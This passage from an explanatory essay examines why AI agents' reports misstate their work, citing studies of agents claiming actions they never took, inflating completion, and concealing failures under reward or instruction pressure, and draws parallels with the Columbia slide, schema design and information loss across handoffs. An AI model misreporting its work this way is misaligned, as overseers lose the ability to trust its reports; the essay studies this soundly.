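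This breakdown probably undercounts problems that agents never mentioned, because users find it easier to challenge a claim than an omission. But the full record usually contains enough evidence to expose a false claim. Yang and colleagues built a program that compares reports with the preceding record, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims.

Users who see only the report may not notice anything wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in a way their users had not expected. In 679 of these (about 10%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it reported updating.

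Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common each failure is. The ranking of failures there had almost no correlation with how many participants in the same researchers' survey had experienced each one. In the survey, 73 experienced users rated 23 kinds of failure, with only 14 to 17 people rating each kind. The kinds they rated as more severe also tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Misreported actions were rated both severe and hard to notice. The survey did not test whether users actually notice these failures.

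### Work that never happened

Some false reports come partly from the harness, the software around a model that runs its tool calls and manages its context. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 bugs from four agent projects. Each bug depended on both a particular response from the model and the way the harness handled it. In 108 of them, the agent appeared to work normally and gave no warning that its result was wrong. In 20 of the 255, the model had made up a statement about its work or surroundings, and 18 of those produced no warning.

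In one bug report about Codex, the agent described starting a development server, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a network request. It had no permission to use those tools, and the log contained no such calls. An agent built with the CrewAI framework returned what looked like web search results without running a search. Another Codex agent said it was continuing and would return when the work was complete, but its run had already ended. A user proposed that the software notify people whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and a developer replied that there was little to do except improve the model.

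These counts come from problems that users noticed, reported and discussed, so they don't measure how common invented work is. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) looks more closely at a single system, a personal assistant that Wu runs with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked healthy. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of them, for example by noticing that a daily digest looked shallow or that an expected analysis had not arrived.

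The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of these failures, partly because Wu included only silent failures, and one that a test caught immediately would not have counted as silent. Wu classified the incidents with an AI collaborator and without independent reviewers, and acknowledges that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the 70% figure.

Only four of the 22 incidents involved fabricated output. Eight, the largest group, involved skipped operational steps or diagnostic tools that gave false reassurance. In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system denied access. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and the system recorded their empty output as normal.

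Ordinary code produced one of the four fabrications. When a weekly review job failed to get a response from its model, a backup program filled the review with leftover headings. It also recorded that the model had succeeded, because it was hard-coded to do so. In another incident, a logging mistake put error messages where a model expected research notes, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Both errors began outside the model, though a reader would probably blame the model for them.

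### Why an agent with no career might inflate a report

Training could influence agents' reports as ambition influences people's. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when a grader scores it highly. If the grader sees only the final report, or trusts a confident one, a false claim of success can score as high as real success, and an honest admission of partial work may score lower.

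There is some evidence that training affects how accurately models report their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5, which had received training against deception, on tasks that required downloading a file that did not exist. GPT-5 disclosed the failure every time, while all 11 models tested disclosed it about 39% of the time on average. But when a file-reading tool was broken, GPT-5 gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5% of cases. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Training seems to improve reporting in some situations without making it reliable in others.

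None of this proves that rewards caused the inflation. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that sees only the report and one with a grader that checks it against the log. Smyth and colleagues did not test the effect of training. *DecepEval* (2026) found that agents deceived more often when their instructions pressured them to report success. In one case, the instructions warned that an honest report would bring a penalty, and the agent overstated its progress even though it understood the defect. This shows that agents respond to incentives in their instructions, but it doesn't explain why they inflate reports without such pressure.

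Agents may also inflate their reports because they imitate people, though this explanation is largely untested. Models learn first from text that people wrote, which presumably includes many optimistic project updates. If imitation is the main cause, a model should inflate its reports even before reinforcement learning. Its reports might also become more favorable when the instructions describe the reader as a superior instead of a colleague. Guo and colleagues compare agents to subordinates who conceal failures from their bosses, but their experiments don't vary the reader's rank.

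A less dramatic possibility is that agents write reports from their plans instead of their results. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "7 locations updated" after adding a tooltip to a program. In one of the seven places, it had imported the necessary code but never used it. The file-review results also fit this explanation, since agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. They may have been restating the assignment instead of describing what they did. But an agent trained to appear successful would produce the same pattern.

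Researchers could test these two explanations against each other by studying work that turns out better than planned. Suppose an agent plans to repair eight files and repairs ten. If it writes its report from the plan, it will sometimes report eight. If it inflates reports because training rewarded apparent success, it has no reason to understate the result. Researchers could also have agents reread their logs before reporting. If most of the inflation disappeared, inattention to results would explain it better than a preference for sounding successful.

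Harness faults clearly explain some of Wu's incidents, but they don't explain the file-review results well. Misleading reports appeared in four companies' agent software, and four open-weight models, all running in Claude Code, gave misleading reports in 65% to 85% of their incomplete runs. To test for a harness fault, a developer could restore the missing information to the agent's context and ask for the report again several times. If every new report is accurate, the harness was probably responsible.

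Unclear instructions matter too, as they did for the employees in Fulk and Mani's survey. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess or simulate results and to report anomalies promptly, the share of tasks in which the models concealed a problem fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50%, and from 78% to 30%. These were 2025 models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of forbidding guesses from that of asking for anomaly reports. But it suggests that much of the concealment came from agents not treating disclosure as part of the job. Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some concealment persisted after the models were given these instructions.

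Rewarding apparent success is currently the best-supported explanation, though much of the evidence is indirect. It can also combine with the other causes. For instance, a grader that never compares reports with logs would not correct an agent that habitually writes its reports from its plan.

### An inflated and an accurate report

Suppose the database worker has the broader task description, which mentions the shutdown, but has not found what caused the mismatches. It could still write:

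> Migration complete. All 2 million records are in the new database, and verification shows a 99.998% match. A few minor discrepancies remain.

The percentage is correct, and the report does mention the problem. But the worker has no evidence that the discrepancies are minor, and "verification shows" makes it sound as though the check succeeded. An accurate report would be only a little longer:

> I copied all 2 million records, but 40 have different totals in the two databases. I have not found the cause. The same fault may have changed other records in ways that comparing totals would not reveal. Please keep the old database until someone has examined those 40 records, which I have listed in a separate file.

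From the second report, the orchestrator learns what the worker doesn't know and why that matters for the shutdown. An automatic check that tested only for a mention of the mismatches would accept both reports.

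## How fixed report formats bury anomalies

A worker that describes its findings accurately can still mislead its orchestrator if the report format has no suitable place for a warning. People have the same problem with forms, slides and status codes, and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented case. On January 24, 2003, while Columbia was in orbit, engineers briefed a NASA manager on possible damage to its left wing. The last line of one slide, under a reassuring title, contained a fact that undermined their analysis. Columbia broke apart eight days later while returning to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

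### The foam strike

About 81 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, a large piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. According to the accident board's chronology, which Spaceflight Now republished, the engineers had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to get pictures of the wing in orbit.

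That same afternoon, before any analysis had begun, senior managers told colleagues that the strike posed no safety issue and that the work could wait until after a holiday weekend. Engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, worked through the weekend anyway and estimated the foam's size and its speed, about 750 feet per second. Both estimates later proved remarkably accurate.

Engineers used a formula called Crater to predict the damage to the heat-resistant tiles under Columbia's wing. It calculates how deep a projectile will penetrate, using the projectile's size, density and speed, the tile's strength and density, and a constant fitted to test results. The test pieces had measured about three cubic inches. For Columbia, Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which could have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater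 had overestimated damage in the tests and because it ignored the stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They had no tests showing that either reason held for a much larger piece.

The panels on the leading edge of the wing were made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate them, and one of the engineers' scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not go through, because it is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but they did not analyze the panels further. The board later concluded that the foam had made a hole in one of the panels, which let in the hot gas that destroyed the wing.

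### How the requests for pictures failed

Page's request for pictures was one of three. On January 21, a contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager, what it would take to get them. The engineers studying the strike, called the Debris Assessment Team, also had their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, ask for pictures. Rocha went through the engineering department instead of the flight's chain of command, which is partly why managers thought the pictures were something the engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

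On the morning of January 22, Hale asked the Defense Department to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They knew of none. She never asked the engineers who were analyzing the strike, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. In *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, Wald and Schwartz (2003) write that Ham later told reporters she had spent much of that day trying to find out who wanted the pictures.

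The engineers heard that they could have pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". When the board later asked what this meant, most of them shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, because without pictures they could not tell where the foam had hit or how much damage it had caused. But to show that pictures were mandatory, they had to prove the danger, and they needed the pictures to do that. They considered adding a slide about the request to their briefing, but dropped the idea.

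At 7 a.m. on January 24, the team briefed Don McCormack, manager of the flight's engineering support room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. According to Spaceflight Now's text of the chronology, the team stressed how little it knew about where the foam had hit, and that it was using Crater far outside its test data. But it concluded that its limited analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

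An hour later, McCormack summarized this for Ham's team without showing the slides. He called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam, where it hit and at what angle. He didn't say that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests. He reported possible tile damage but no sign that heat would burn through the wing. Ham asked whether that meant only repairs after landing, and McCormack said it did. The official minutes of the meeting left out the strike.

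### The key slide, line by line

The slide that later became famous compared the Columbia strike with earlier tests. Its title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a manager could easily take to mean that the tiles were probably safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a page of its report, headed "Engineering by Viewgraphs", to the slide and an analysis of it by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, who pointed out that "conservatism" described the choice of test models, not the damage to Columbia.

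Below the title was a large bullet about the engineers' review of the foam tests behind Crater and some more recent data. An indented line read that Crater had "significantly" overpredicted how far foam penetrated the tile coating. This was true of the tests and was the evidence for the title. The slide omitted Crater's alarming prediction for Columbia, although the briefing covered Crater's results separately.

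Three smaller bullets followed, each with a qualification indented beneath it. According to one, penetration depended on the foam's speed at right angles to the tile, and this varied with the size of the piece. Another began with the reassuring point that soft foam needs "significant" energy to break the hard coating, but the line below read "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity", where "it" meant damage to the tiles. According to the third, foam could do "significant" damage once it was through the coating, and small differences in energy could then matter a great deal.

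The most important information came last. An indented line read "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database", and an even smaller line gave the volumes, 1,920 cubic inches for the foam that hit Columbia and 3 for the test piece. Readers had to divide the two numbers to learn that the foam was 640 times larger than the test piece. The board later reduced the estimate to about 400 times, which was still far outside the tested range.

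Tufte counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a largely irrelevant test to "an amount of damage so that everyone dies". The slide arranged 11 simple sentences in six levels of hierarchy. He suggested a better title ending with "Irrelevance of Two Models".

The slide's title was wrong even in the engineers' sense of "conservative". Engineers call a model conservative when its errors are on the safe side, so that it predicts more damage than will happen. Old Structures' *Modeling and Understanding, Part 6 and the End For Now* (2019) explains that engineers' models are never perfectly accurate but have to be "wrong in a predictable manner". To an engineer, the title was therefore ordinary technical language for the fact that Crater had overestimated damage in tests. But the engineers could predict the direction of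 Crater's errors only for three-cubic-inch pieces. As the last two lines of the slide showed, they had no data on pieces hundreds of times larger.

The board could easily see how a senior manager might read this slide without realizing that it concerned "a life-threatening situation". It wrote that condensing an analysis onto a standard form or slide inevitably loses information, and that placement and wording can misrepresent what matters most. During the investigation, NASA officials repeatedly gave the board similar slides instead of technical reports, which the board took as a sign of a wider communication problem at the agency.

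### How much the slide mattered

Tufte blames the software as well as the people who used it. In replies to readers on his website (*Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, 2003), he calls PowerPoint "inherently defective" for serious technical work. He argues that if capable people produce thousands of poor presentations, the tool is a more likely cause than the users. When a reader asked for an independent comparison with other methods, Tufte cited the board's experience and his own comparisons, but no controlled experiment.

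The design expert Don Norman disagrees with Tufte. In *PowerPoint Usability*, he told Atkinson that the engineers put the crucial fact at the bottom because they did not think it was important, so the real fault was in their analysis. Atkinson's *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint* lists Norman among five specialists who reject Tufte's case. One of Tufte's readers similarly said that the reasoning would have been just as muddled in a word processor.

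Norman is right that the slide reflected the engineers' conclusion. But the chronology suggests they did care about the uncertainty, because they stressed it in the briefing and had spent days trying to get pictures. They seem to have treated the size mismatch as a qualification to their conclusion, when it was a reason not to reach one. A format that puts the conclusion in large type and the qualifications in small type makes this mistake easier to commit and harder to notice.

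Replacing slides with written reports would not necessarily have helped. In the discussion under Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005), a reader objected that many professional reports bury their conclusions in long, repetitive text. Tufte replied that concise reports in full sentences would still be an enormous improvement. He also noted that the engineers had prepared the slides in two or three days during a crisis.

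IEEE ProComm's *Engineering by PowerPoint* (2019) describes a communications firm's PowerPoint revision of the slide. The revision organizes the data as three experiments, each with its source, results and conclusions, and states clearly that the tests were insufficient to show that the shuttle was safe. This is good evidence that a slide could have conveyed the warning, but weaker evidence that the engineers could have written such a slide, because the firm already knew how the flight had ended.

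The slide also can't have caused NASA to cancel the request for pictures, because NASA did that on January 22, two days before the briefing. A clearer slide might have reversed the decision, though. McCormack spoke to Ham's team without the slides, so the managers at that meeting missed the 640-fold difference because his spoken summary left it out, not because they overlooked a small bullet.

Tufte also criticized the managers, telling Wald and Schwartz that although the managers had received a "double filtering" of the analysis, with summary lines much more optimistic than the evidence beneath them, their real fault was not looking past those summaries. The most reasonable conclusion is that the analysis was weak, the slide made its weakness hard to see, and managers who already believed foam was harmless had little reason to look for it. In a passage of its report that Tufte quotes, the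 board likewise found that the slide's headings and layout served "to highlight what management already believed".

Harris (2004) reports in *Missing the Point* that after the accident, NASA sometimes banned PowerPoint briefings and required engineers to write some technical reports in narrative form. Ralph Roe, one of the managers who had seen no need for pictures of the wing, later led a new NASA safety center. He told Harris that slides were good for briefings and status reports, but that a full technical report should always be available to support them.

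### From slides to schemas

AI agents can send each other structured data instead of prose. The usual format is JSON, which stores data as named fields with values, such as a "status" field with the value "success". A schema specifies which fields a report must contain and what kinds of values each can hold. Developers like schemas because ordinary programs can read the report without interpreting sentences. For example, a program can start the next step as soon as it reads that the status is "success".

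The simplest way a schema can bury an anomaly is by having no place for it. A schema can forbid any field it does not list, and some software enforces this while the model writes, by blocking every token that would break the rules. A worker under such a schema can't add a "warning" field, however serious its finding. It might fit the warning into a text field meant for something else, but if every field holds a number or a fixed label, it has nowhere to write one. NASA's engineers faced a milder version of this problem when they wanted pictures and managers asked for a "requirement" or a "mandatory need". The engineers had a good reason, but it didn't fit the category.

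Fixed categories also remove detail. After Ham and McCormack agreed to treat the strike as a repair issue for after landing, nobody on the management team needed to discuss the size of the foam. Categories can also determine what enters the record. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that when foam broke off the same part of the tank in October 2002, managers classified the loss as an "action" instead of the more serious "In-Flight Anomaly". NASA's problem database included only foam strikes that managers had declared In-Flight Anomalies, so anyone who searched it would have underestimated how often foam strikes happened.

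Tufte makes a similar criticism of the green, yellow and red status markers common in government reports. They replace numbers with colors, and the reader cannot tell what cutoffs the author used. He recommends giving the number and the judgment separately. An agent's status field has the same weakness if its only values are "success", "partial" and "failed". The reports of normal completion in the robotics project described earlier may have been correct about how each episode ended, but they contained nothing about whether the robot had touched its target.

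Unlike a slide, a JSON report has no large type, and a language model that reads the whole report receives the last field as well as the first. In this respect it may be a better reader than a hurried manager. But an orchestrator's software can be much worse. If a program reads only the status and sends the rest to a log, a warning in a "notes" field has no effect, whereas someone might still notice a small bullet on a slide.

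The order of the fields may also affect what the worker writes. A language model writes from beginning to end, and each word depends on those before it. If the schema puts "status" first, the worker has to choose a verdict before writing down the evidence, and it may then describe the evidence to suit the verdict. NASA's managers also heard the verdict first at their January 24 meeting. Early on, an official reported having told the crew there were "no concerns" about the strike, and the managers did not hear the damage assessment until about 25 minutes later. Putting the status field last would at least make the worker set out its findings first. The order might matter less for models that reason at length before writing the report, since they can weigh the evidence before filling in any field.

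These parallels show how a schema could hide an anomaly, but not how often it does. To measure this, a researcher could give a worker the same full record containing an anomaly many times and change only the report format. The formats would be free text, a closed schema, and a schema with an open field, with the status either first or last. The researcher would then compare the share of reports in each format that mentioned the anomaly. Records with no anomaly would show how many false alarms the open field produces.

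### What required fields do well

Structure can also keep a warning visible. The improved version of the Columbia slide was more structured than the original, because it gave every experiment the same headings. A standard form with fields for the size of the largest piece tested and the size of the piece that hit the shuttle would have put 3 and 1,920 next to each other. If the minutes of Ham's meetings had required a list of unresolved problems, someone would have had to list the foam strike or decide to leave it out.

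The main advantage of a required field is that even an empty one conveys information. When a free-text report mentions no mismatches, the orchestrator can't tell whether the worker found none or never looked. If the schema requires a list of unexplained differences, an empty list is a claim that there were none, and a program can compare that claim with the worker's log. A separate field for checks the worker did not perform would distinguish "none found" from "not checked".

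However, requiring a field doesn't ensure that a worker fills it in truthfully. In the file-review experiments by Smyth and colleagues, agents often claimed a complete review even though they had been instructed to explain how they chose its scope. A required field may therefore turn some omissions into false statements. This is still an improvement if the statements are checked, because a program can test a false claim more easily than it can detect a missing one. Without such a check, a false statement may be worse than an omission because it gives the orchestrator an explicit assurance to rely on.

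Software can also fill in a field wrongly when no model is involved. Wu's backup program had a hard-coded success value, so the field was present and valid but contained no information about what had happened.

Each additional required field also gives the worker more to write and the orchestrator more to read. A worker filling in 30 fields for a routine job will use tokens to write "none" or "not applicable" in most of them, and the orchestrator will have to read the result. It makes sense to reserve required fields for recurring dangers, such as differences in amounts of money, and to use an open field for the rest.

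### The 40 records in two schemas

Suppose the orchestrator in the database example requires a report in this format, and the schema allows no other fields:

```json
{
  "status": "success",
  "records_copied": 2000000,
  "records_missing": 0,
  "match_percent": 100.0
}
```

The worker has found the 40 mismatched totals, but the schema has no field for them. They could affect only the match percentage, which is 99.998 but rounds to 100.0 because the schema specifies one decimal place. The status is also defensible, since the job was to copy the records and the worker copied them all. The worker has followed its instructions exactly, and the orchestrator has no sign that anything is wrong.

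A different schema could ask for findings before the verdict and leave room for things the designer did not foresee:

```json
{
  "records_copied": 2000000,
  "records_missing": 0,
  "totals_compared": 2000000,
  "totals_different": 40,
  "unexpected_findings": [
    {
      "finding": "40 records have different totals in the two databases",
      "cause": "unknown",
      "possible_effect": "The same fault may have changed other records",
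      "evidence": "mismatched_totals.csv"
    }
  ],
  "not_checked": ["Fields that do not affect a record's total"],
  "status": "needs_review"
}
```

This version is longer, but still far shorter than the worker's log. It gives counts instead of a percentage, so rounding can't hide 40 records among 2 million. The open field accepts any finding, including one unrelated to totals. The "needs_review" value lets a worker report that a copy is complete but possibly wrong, which it would have to misdescribe if it could choose only between "success" and "failed".

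The evidence field serves the same purpose as the technical report that Roe wanted behind every set of slides. It points to a file with the 40 account numbers, both sets of totals and the query that found the differences. The orchestrator can open that file without reading the rest of the log. A program can confirm that the file exists and contains 40 records. It could not check a sentence about "a few minor discrepancies" in this way.

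## What repeated summarizing removes

Even a careful report with its evidence attached is usually summarized again. The worker may have written it from a compacted history, the orchestrator may later compact its own copy, and the person who ordered the work then reads a summary of what is left. A warning can disappear even if every summary is accurate and no agent exaggerates. Organization theorists described part of the reason long before AI agents existed, and a 2026 experiment with hidden rules measured it.

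### Conclusions without their evidence

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published 1958) uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on inferences drawn from evidence in place of the evidence itself. The recipient then can't easily judge whether the inferences are right, and mostly has to decide how far to trust the sender. After the Thiokol caucus, for example, the people at Marshall received a recommendation without the disagreement behind it.

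Organizations and agent teams both need summaries, but a summarized conclusion looks much the same whether the evidence for it was strong or weak.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the equivalent problem in agents. Before it acts, an agent may be almost evenly split between two tools or two readings of a request. But the software accepts only one tool call, or one value in a field, so a near-tie and a confident choice can produce the same text. The next agent may notice later that something is wrong, but it has to work out the risk for itself because it was not told about the earlier uncertainty. In the paper's tests on several models, every model was less overconfident when it received a signal of that uncertainty.

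They propose passing on part of the first model's internal state, because a single confidence score can't show whether the doubt came from thin evidence or from an ambiguous request. They object to written explanations because these depend on phrasing and may be badly calibrated. That matters for small differences in probability, but it seems less of a problem for a warning like "cause unknown", which only has to be kept in the next summary.

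### How much survives six transfers

*Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967) calculates how much information is lost to filtering in a hierarchy. If each official screens out half of the data before passing the rest upward, (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 of it, or about 1.6%, remains after six transfers. In general, if a share *r* survives each transfer, *rⁿ* survives *n* transfers, so even officials who kept 90% each time would deliver only 53% after six.

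A finding can easily go through six transfers in an agent team. Anthropic's software allows three layers of workers by default, and a finding from the bottom layer may go through the worker's compaction, three reports, the orchestrator's compaction and the final answer to the user.

Downs's arithmetic is only an illustration, because it treats every item alike. Real summarizers choose what to keep, and a fact that seems important to one official will probably seem important to the next. If they choose well, the surviving 1/64 is the part the top official needs. Facts are at risk when nobody at the bottom can see their importance. Summaries can also introduce mistakes. Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in a chain and with the complexity of the message.

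A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a firmer limit. Let X be the true state of the work, Y a report about it, and Z a summary whose writer saw only Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. In plain words, rewriting a report can't add information about the work that the report did not contain. The two sides are equal only if the summary keeps everything the report contained about X.

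A summary can lose information in the technical sense without losing anything important. For example, leaving out the time of every command removes a lot of information, but usually nothing that anyone will miss. The inequality also doesn't account for the reader's limits. A model may get more out of one clear page than out of a 50,000-token log of the same facts, because its recall gets worse as its context window fills. The inequality no longer applies if the writer of Z can look at the work again.

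*KVMem* (2026) explains why a summarizer can't always tell what is important. Because a summary is shorter than the history it replaces, two histories can produce the same summary. "Some tests failed" could describe three failures in one file or thirty across the whole program, and an agent that later needs to know which can't find out from the summary. A summary is in effect a prediction about what the session will need later, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) puts it, and an anomaly is hard to predict because the plan did not allow for it.

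### What retelling does to a story

Psychologists have studied chains of retelling since Frederic Bartlett published *Remembering* in 1932. Bartlett had one person read an unfamiliar story and write it down from memory, then gave that version to the next person, and so on. The stories became shorter and more conventional as strange details dropped out or turned into familiar ones.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, connects these experiments with later mathematical models in which each learner sees only the previous learner's output and combines it with what it already expected. The models predict that the original evidence is gradually lost and the chain drifts toward the expectations its members shared at the start.

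If agents behave like this, an anomaly is the kind of detail a chain would lose. An orchestrator and its workers often run on the same model, so they presumably share many expectations about how a database copy normally goes. However, most agents in a chain also do some work and gather new evidence, which the simplest models of such chains leave out.

### Worlds with hidden rules

When an agent's note on a real task omits something, it is hard to tell whether the agent knew it. Liu avoided this problem by building 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the experimenter knows but the agent does not. An agent plays one "life" at a time. It reads a screen of text, replies with one to five short actions and sees what happens. A life ends when the agent runs out of moves, triggers a rule that stops everything, or reaches a goal that nobody has described to it. A row of five marks shows the agent's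 progress, so each life scores between 0 and 5.

In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation. The second completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move first. After three moves without a correct completion, everything stops. The agent wins by completing the operation four times. It sees only that lamps change and lives end, and has to work out the rest.

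Each world comes in 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts. Consecutive lives use different versions, so a rule learned in one life always helps in the next, but a winning route doesn't. The names are invented words, so a model can't infer from them what things do.

The rules of all the worlds together amount to 323 facts, so Liu could check notes fact by fact. Each world also has a designer's note that gives its complete rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and 0.6% without it. So an agent that leaves the rules out of its own 300-character note had room for them, and if its successor fails, that is probably because it doesn't know the rules, not because it can't follow them.

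Liu compared six conditions. In "Solo", the agent gets no help, and in "Oracle", it gets the designer's note. These two set the ends of the scale. The other four are sequences of eight lives that use the same versions of the world in the same order. The table describes these four and gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in lives 5 to 8 on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| Condition | What the player of each life receives | What the writer of each note has seen | Marks |
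|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The previous player's 300-character note | That note and one life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay | The previous player's 300-character note | That note and the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Record relay | The record of every earlier life | No notes | 4.29 |
| Memory | Its own full history, because one agent plays all eight lives | No notes | 4.24 |

Relay resembles an ordinary chain of handoffs. Liu defines the handoff loss as the Memory score minus the Relay score, and splits it into three parts. Writing M for Memory, F for Record relay, C for Compaction relay and R for Relay,

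M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

M − F is the loss from changing the agent, since a new agent has the same record but did not experience the events in it. F − C is the loss from shortening the record to 300 characters once. C − R is the further loss from doing so repeatedly, with each writer working from the previous note.

### Where the loss comes from

All six models, from two providers, did worse in Relay than in Memory across the full set of worlds. Depending on the model, the notes failed to pass on 19% to 48% of the gain from keeping a full history. The loss was smallest for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, and largest for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal in 74% of its later lives in Memory and 57% in Relay. After eight generations, most of the chains had got about as far as a single agent gets in four lives, and they were still improving.

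Liu detected no loss in performance from replacing the agent. New agents with the full record did as well as the original for GPT-6.1 Sol, somewhat better for GPT-6 Astra and perhaps slightly worse for GPT-5.6 Terra, where the difference could have been due to chance. A new agent can evidently learn from another agent's experience if it can read the full record.

Repeated compression caused the largest part of the loss for the two strongest models. Letting the writer see the full record, with the same 300-character limit, recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra on the ten worlds where each had lost the most. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, it recovered only 40%, and compressing once caused about as much loss as compressing repeatedly.

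Choosing the worlds with the largest losses probably exaggerates the benefit of the full record, because some of those chains may have been unlucky. When Liu ran Compaction relay on all 56 worlds with GPT-6.1 Sol, the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%. Most of that gain came from the ten worst worlds, and the full record made little difference on the other 46.

Better instructions for writing notes did not make up for the lack of the record. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary 300-character notes, 1.98 when Liu asked each writer to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when the writer had to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. With 1,500-character notes, the score was 3.83 for the plain request and 3.49 when Liu asked the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it could not explain.

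An ordinary note of 1,500 characters did slightly better than a 300-character note written from the full record. Liu attributes this to the longer note having room for raw observations as well as conclusions, which makes it a partial substitute for the record. Lengthening the note to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

The losses also depended on how hard each world was for the model. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds it could solve within two lives when it kept its history, 0.62 on those it solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 on those it solved later or never. Weaker models lost relatively little on the hardest worlds, which they couldn't learn anyway, and more on worlds that were easy for the strongest models. Using a stronger model therefore moves the loss to harder problems, which may well be the ones people give it.

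### Missing facts and wrong facts

By the fifth life, GPT-6.1 Sol's Relay notes contained about half of the facts, and they did not improve after that. A fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time. At that rate, about half of the correct facts would survive six transfers, far more than Downs's 1/64. But the chains were poor at adding facts, and one missing from a note appeared in the next only 14% of the time.

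There was only limited evidence of the drift that Bartlett's experiments would suggest. In late notes, GPT-6.1 Sol got 6% of the facts wrong, and GPT-6 Astra 4%. On the ten worst worlds, though, 18% of the claims in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes were false, and another 65% described events in a single game that would not help in the next. The invented names may have kept drift low, since the models had few expectations about them. A chain of agents working on a familiar kind of job might change the evidence more to fit what they expect.

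Liu concludes that "an agent cannot hand over what it has not yet understood". If a rule takes several lives to work out, no single agent has seen enough to state it. Each agent has a few observations it can't yet interpret and leaves most of them out of its summary, so the next agent can't compare them with its own.

### A pattern that no single report contains

Many anomalies may mean little on their own, and a sensible person would not stop work over one mismatch, one slow response or one eroded O-ring. Several cases together can show a pattern that warns of a problem, but someone can see it only if the individual cases are still there to compare.

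Suppose the customer database is too large for one worker, so three workers copy it in turn, starting with the oldest accounts. Each copies about 667,000 records and writes a short note for whoever comes next. The first worker finds 4 mismatched totals and writes that a few totals differ and that it doesn't know why. The second finds 11. It has read only "a few", so it can't tell that the number has nearly tripled, and it writes that some totals differ in both batches for an unknown reason. The third finds 25 and reports to the orchestrator that some totals differ throughout for an unknown reason.

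All of these statements are true, and none is more favorable than the evidence. But the information that reaches the orchestrator after three handoffs doesn't show that mismatches are six times as common among the newest accounts as among the oldest. If the 40 mismatches were spread at random, each batch would have about 13. A rise from 4 to 25 suggests that the fault involves something the company introduced fairly recently, perhaps a new kind of discount, rather than harmless rounding. The first worker had no reason to treat its exact count as important, because 4 means little without the 11 and 25 from the later batches.

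A writer with all three records could make this comparison in one line. A chain of workers could also make it if their report format required the number of mismatches, but only if the designer had thought to count them. A count would not have helped if the detail that mattered had been the currency of the accounts or the month the customers signed up.

### Handoffs in real programming tasks

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied what happens when one coding agent takes over another's unfinished work. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems with tests to check solutions, and interrupted the first agent at up to three points: after its first edit to the program, its first test result, and its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 interrupted tasks. A second agent then received the half-changed program alone, with the first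 agent's full log, with a free-form summary, or with structured notes that had fields for things like test evidence and remaining uncertainty. Three models served as the second agent, for a total of 2,172 runs.

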